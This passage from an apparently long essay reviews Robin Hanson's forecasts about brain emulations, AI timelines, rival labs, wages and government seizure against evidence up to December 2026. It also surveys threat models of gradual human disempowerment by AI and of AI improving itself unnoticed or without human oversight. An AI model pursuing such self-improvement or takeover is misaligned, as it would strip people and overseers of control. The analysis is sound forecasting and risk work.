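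Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays that compared AI to oil. A government that lives on oil money does not need a productive population, and many oil-rich governments neglect or repress theirs. Drago and Laine feared that governments and companies would have equally little reason to invest in people once AI did most of the work. Norway has avoided this problem, probably in part because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. Political scientists still disagree about how much oil harms democracy. If the comparison with AI holds, countries need to strengthen their institutions and spread ownership before machines replace most workers, and gradual progress gives them time to do it.

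Kulveit and colleagues distinguished relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or state payments while AIs make more and more of the decisions. This is very close to Hanson's "rich but marginalized lineage". In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford food, land or energy because AIs can outbid them. Hanson expected property law to keep human disempowerment relative. Kulveit and colleagues were less confident, because they thought institutions would have little reason to protect people they did not need.

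Qatar offers some evidence that a state can provide for citizens whose labour it hardly needs. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of its population and do most of the work, while the state's revenue comes largely from gas and oil. Citizens receive generous benefits and have very little political power, which looks much more like relative than absolute disempowerment. But Qatar's rulers share a nationality, a religion and often family ties with their citizens, and an AI-run state would share none of these with humans.

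An em economy would keep some of the protections that Kulveit and colleagues thought AI would remove. Its taxpayers, soldiers, shoppers and storytellers would all be copies of people, so its institutions would still have to suit something like a human mind, though not a human body, which needs farmland and clean air. AIs not copied from people might not even have humanlike minds.

Laboratory tests of individual AIs would do little to prevent this, because each AI might do its job well in the world that *Gradual Disempowerment* presents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain of events, from more capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford to survive. Much of the work of prevention would have to happen late in that chain, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are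 met. Kulveit and colleagues proposed some ways to slow the process, but wrote that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

### Would people let it happen?

People might fight back long before they lost control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for treating the public as onlookers. He argued that both describe many ways in which one problem worsens another, but none in which people's reactions slow the process. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already held strikes and hunger strikes and tried to sabotage training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did.

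Jedlička also doubted Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that disempowerment would be worldwide. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. He thought countries would probably adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways.

These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička used "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting very advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived. He imagined a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, facing a movement of people who have lost their work or their independence. Such a conflict might stop disempowerment, but it might also lead both sides to rely more on AI for propaganda, policing and weapons.

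Christiano had acknowledged in 2019 that some states might slow down substantially, but he thought they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. How quickly depends on how fast other economies grow. If they double every four years, a country whose own economy stands still for a year becomes about 16 percent smaller relative to them. If they double every month, it becomes about 4,000 times smaller. Countries could therefore choose their own pace early in the transition without falling far behind, but probably not once growth had become as fast as Hanson predicted.

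The machine-breakers did not stop the spread of machinery, and Jedlička accepted that their direct impact was often short-lived. British workers later won better pay, legal trade unions and the vote, but factory owners still needed their labor. A strike by workers AI can replace would put much less pressure on employers.

This creates a problem for Hanson's advice to wait. He compared early work on AI risk to worrying about cars, television or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. Waiting makes sense for design faults in AI, because engineers can understand a system much better once it exists. It makes less sense when people need bargaining power, because they may learn what to ask for only as they become less able to insist on it. A law that gave every citizen a share in AI companies would be much easier to pass while those companies still needed human workers and customers.

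## How have the forecasts fared so far?

By December 2026, Hanson's forecast that brain emulation would come before ordinary AI looked wrong, because ordinary AI had advanced far faster than he expected. His forecast that rival AI projects would stay close together had held so far. The leap in economic growth he predicted had not begun, so most of his forecasts about wages and human power remained untested. In the verdicts below, "supported" means events so far fit the forecast, even if the outcome is years away.

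### Emulation before ordinary AI

In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson guessed that the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century was to stop trying to understand the mind and "simply focus on copying the brain". He thought other routes were unlikely to succeed soon. One was Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people had been entering, mostly by hand, for 23 years. Hanson allowed that Cyc might one day have enough knowledge to read everything ever written, and would then learn faster as its knowledge grew.

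Large language models learned directly from text. OpenAI's chief scientist describes modern AI mostly as training a program to predict a very large body of data and then harnessing the intelligence that results (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Nobody copied a brain to do this, and programmers did not write the intelligence by hand, as Yudkowsky had expected they would.

Brain emulation is much further behind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, count a model as an emulation only if it behaves like a brain because of the same internal processes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out. To build an emulation, researchers have to record a brain's activity, map its wiring and combine the two in a working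 model.

No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to detect each signal. In the essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the report's project lead, writes that the record is about half of a tiny worm's 300 neurons, recorded for a few minutes.

Mapping has gone better, with the cost per neuron falling from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent maps of small animals. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. The map includes about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). A human brain has 86 billion, so mapping one for a billion dollars would require getting the cost down to about one cent per neuron.

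Hobbyists soon connected the fly map to video games, and some viewers thought they were watching an uploaded fly. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines how the demonstrations worked and concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". One virtual fly seemed to play a rhythm game, but its maker had trained it heavily on a single song, and it could not play others.

More serious work has produced realistic movement. At a neuroscience conference in November 2026, researchers presented a digital fly in which they had connected each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it. When they prompted the fly to turn, neurons that adjust its walk became active in much the same pattern as in a living fly, according to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). Earlier that year, the company Eon Systems had shown a software copy of 139,255 fly neurons making a simulated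 body walk and groom. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that this copy cannot form memories.

Memory is a serious problem for Hanson's scenario. Most brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed, whereas real connections change as an animal learns. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that a human emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but Hanson's plumber has to remember what he is doing for at least two hours. If engineers let the connections change but got the rules slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble someone who had been taking a mind-altering drug for years, with a different personality and different ways of learning.

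Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any particular person. Hanson's em lawyer is valuable because she wakes up already knowing contract law, whereas a generic emulation would have to learn a trade first.

Schons thought researchers might emulate a fly or young fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He added that the human date could be 20 to 50 years out. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". In 2008, Hanson expected good enough scans and computers in a few decades.

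Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and the 2026 memo puts their funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. It forecasts that emulation will arrive after AI that can match humans, perhaps by a year or more, once AI has sped up the research. Ems might therefore still appear, but in an economy that other machines already run. This evidence contradicts the forecast, unless AI progress stalls for decades.

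### Computing power as the last missing piece

In 2011, Hanson's answer to fears that the first em project would suddenly take over depended on his guess that cheap computing power would arrive after brain scanning and brain models.

The evidence now favours a remark Hanson made in IEEE Spectrum three years before, that detailed models of neurons might take longest. Zanichelli and colleagues found that a shortage of biological data limits the field more than a shortage of processing power. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The team had to guess much of the wiring from a scan of one author's brain that was a million times too coarse to show individual cells.

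Ems would still be very expensive to run today. The 2026 memo estimates that running one at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, mainly because of the memory required. At 20,000 chips and $2 per chip per hour, an em would cost $40,000 an hour. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 ems.

That number is small, but if the stock of chips doubled every year, the chips could run about two billion ems in twenty years, before Schons expects anyone to have a good enough human model. Whoever built the first em could then create a large workforce very quickly, which is the case Hanson conceded would be dangerous. The forecast has been contradicted so far.

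### Two to four centuries for ordinary AI

Hanson based his timing for ordinary AI on conversations in which he asked researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries, the estimate he used in *The Age of Em* in 2016, and AI would have covered only another 2.5 to 5 percent between 2016 and 2026.

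In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI and careers, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only company leaders somewhat overestimated it. Todd included his own mistakes.

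| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
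| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| Effects on GDP and employment | not yet large (Todd and most forecasters) | not yet large |

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Hanson had asked experts about past progress, which should be easier to judge than the future, but an expert who says a field is 10 percent of the way to human ability still has to guess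 how much remains.

Progress on practical work is harder to measure. The evaluator METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that an AI can usually complete. This time used to double about every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google.

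Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI is about to take over every office job, but it does little to support an estimate of two to four centuries. Progress so far contradicts that estimate, which could now be right only if progress almost stopped. The broader forecast Hanson shared with Yudkowsky, that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century of 2008, has held up much better. However, Hanson thought emulation was the best hope of meeting that date, and ordinary AI is now the main reason to expect it.

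### Rival projects that stay close together

In 2008, Hanson put the chance of a single hand-written AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent. In IEEE Spectrum, he described people who imagined one machine improving itself "unnoticed, within a week" and then taking over the world, but he did not expect this anytime soon.

Since then, the lead has passed between firms. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist tracked OpenAI and Anthropic on an index that combines many tests of ability. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and it pulled ahead. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, and it took the lead. nostalgebraist suspected that both firms had gained from the same training method, about a year apart. If so, this closely matches Hanson's expectation that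 a good idea would give its first user only a temporary advantage.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best private ones. The leading projects are also large businesses, nothing like "a brain in a box in a basement". OpenAI and Anthropic together had $100 billion in yearly revenue by July 2026 and needed vast numbers of chips made by other companies. That revenue was still only about a thousandth of world output.

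Firms do keep important secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that rival developers could use these confidential details to move faster. Anthropic evidently had useful knowledge that its rivals lacked, so leaks would matter, but the redactions don't show how quickly leaks happen.

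In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal record of how well its models predict text, although he knew this would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published his own company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), saying he was responding in kind. Both companies shared measurements of their progress, which are much less useful to a rival than the methods behind it.

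A lead of a few months is fairly harmless while the economy grows slowly. At 3 percent growth a year, a six-month head start is worth about 1.5 percent, but if the economy doubled every month, it would be worth a factor of 64. Close rivals in 2026 are therefore weaker evidence about a period of very fast growth, when catching up in six months might be too late. The forecast is supported so far.

### AI that speeds up its own development

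Pachocki's data contain the most striking sign that AI might be starting to get better at improving AI, the feedback Yudkowsky expected. The data cover "pretraining loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, taken before developers train it further to reason, write code and follow instructions.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Their calculation excludes OpenAI's newest internal model, which is unreleased and further ahead still, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The post also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that OpenAI's measurement method may explain the curve's shape. Its author doubts this,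 but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of data.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gave a more ordinary explanation for the jump, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. One of OpenAI's founders had described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. gw estimated that its successor followed five or six months later, long enough for a large training run, which usually takes three or four months. In this account, people solved an old problem and then used computing power that had become available in the meantime, so AI did not have to do much of the research.

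Pretraining loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. In response to OpenAI's chart, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

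Other measures are inconclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, before AI agents were good enough to do much research. But one of its four measures, based on unusual programming tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR had access to Anthropic's confidential evidence but thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

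The people running these projects take the possibility seriously. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods, partly made by AI, is possible as early as 2027. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Such self-improvement would be much like the process I. J. Good described in 1965. If it happened at several firms at about the same speed, Yudkowsky would be right about the feedback and Hanson about locality. The question remains undecided.

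### An economy that doubles every year or two

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson reported a median prediction from his study of long-run growth that, in about 2025, the world economy would start doubling every one to two years. He warned of large uncertainties. He also noted that some people expected machine intelligence around 2025 because cheap computers would by then have hardware as powerful as a human brain.

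To double in two years, an economy must grow by 41 percent a year, and to double in one year it must grow by 100 percent. The world economy has recently grown by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Todd found that AI had no large effect on output or employment by October 2026, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. Although AI had become much more capable than they predicted, its effect on the wider economy was not much larger than they predicted.

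Hanson soon moved his own date of 2025. His worked example of 2000 put the first noticeable effect in 2041, and in 2008 he suggested that the change was either overdue or due by about 2075. The lack of a change by 2025 therefore contradicts his first estimate but is little evidence about the later ones. In his worked example, explosive growth follows the first visible effect by about six years, so growth figures would look normal in 2026 whether the change was never coming or was due to begin in 2030. His forecast of the size of the jump therefore remains undecided.

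### Wages that fall with computer prices

Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that once machines could do most jobs, "human labor would no longer earn most income". By one measure, this has already happened in the United States. The *International Business Times* reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

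The figure is less dramatic than it looks because gross domestic income includes sales and property taxes and the money businesses set aside to replace worn-out equipment. It also records self-employed people's earnings separately from employees' pay. Hanson used a broader estimate, in which about two-thirds of income in rich countries went to wages. Labour's share can also fall because companies have more power to raise prices, profits rise during an investment boom, or industries that employ few people grow faster than others.

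His 1998 model is much more specific. It predicts that wages will fall as fast as computer prices while growth jumps. The table compares his main example with American figures from late 2026.

| | Hanson's example, before machine workers | Hanson's example, after | United States, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.3 percent a year | 45 percent a year | 4.3 percent, as an annual rate |
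| Growth of output per person or per hour | about 3 percent per person | more than 40 percent per person | 2.1 percent per hour |
| Share of income paid to human workers | steady | falls by more than half each year | just under half |

The American growth figure is the government's revised estimate for a single strong quarter, and it happens to match the growth rate of Hanson's economy before machine workers arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for output per hour is at the low end of its range for the past two years. If Hanson's second phase had begun, labour's share would have fallen from about 50 percent to 23 percent within a year.

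Labour's share of output can fall without wages falling. If output per hour rises by 2.1 percent in a year, hourly pay still rises as long as labour's share falls by less than about one percentage point. Confirming the model would require hourly pay to fall across many occupations for several years, while output grew unusually fast and AI did the work. The model is still neither confirmed nor refuted. So far, the figures fit an economy in which machines mostly complement people, the phase that Hanson expected to come first.

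### A government that seizes the leading project

In November 2008, Shulman predicted that any major government that understood what the first em project could do would seize it. No ems exist, but in 2026 the United States government showed how quickly it could act against an AI company. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, describes what happened.

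In June, a presidential order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the article, companies now face a licensing system in practice.

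Delaying a product is very different from seizing a company. Anthropic kept its models, researchers and profits, and could still use the models internally. Shulman expected a government to seize a project because the project could give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over other countries, and no AI has yet offered such an advantage. The events of June are better evidence for his assumption that governments will intervene, and they weaken Hanson's scenario, which describes a world that does "the least to avoid it".

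The 19-day delay also happened while the economy was growing slowly. If output had been doubling every month, it would have grown by about half before Anthropic got its models back. A company would then have had much more to lose by complying, and a government much more to gain by taking control.

AI companies have also begun to discuss limits of their own. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that companies had agreed under the White House Accords to develop shared safety standards. Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its AI. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but thought that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica, one drawback is that companies might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which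 has its own safety problems, and another is that they could use the wait to find better ways to train the next model.

A shared limit would leave the companies in private hands, which might reduce the pressure for a government to take one over. But it could also give officials an obvious moment to step in when a company reached the limit and wanted to continue. The forecast of a government seizure remains undecided.
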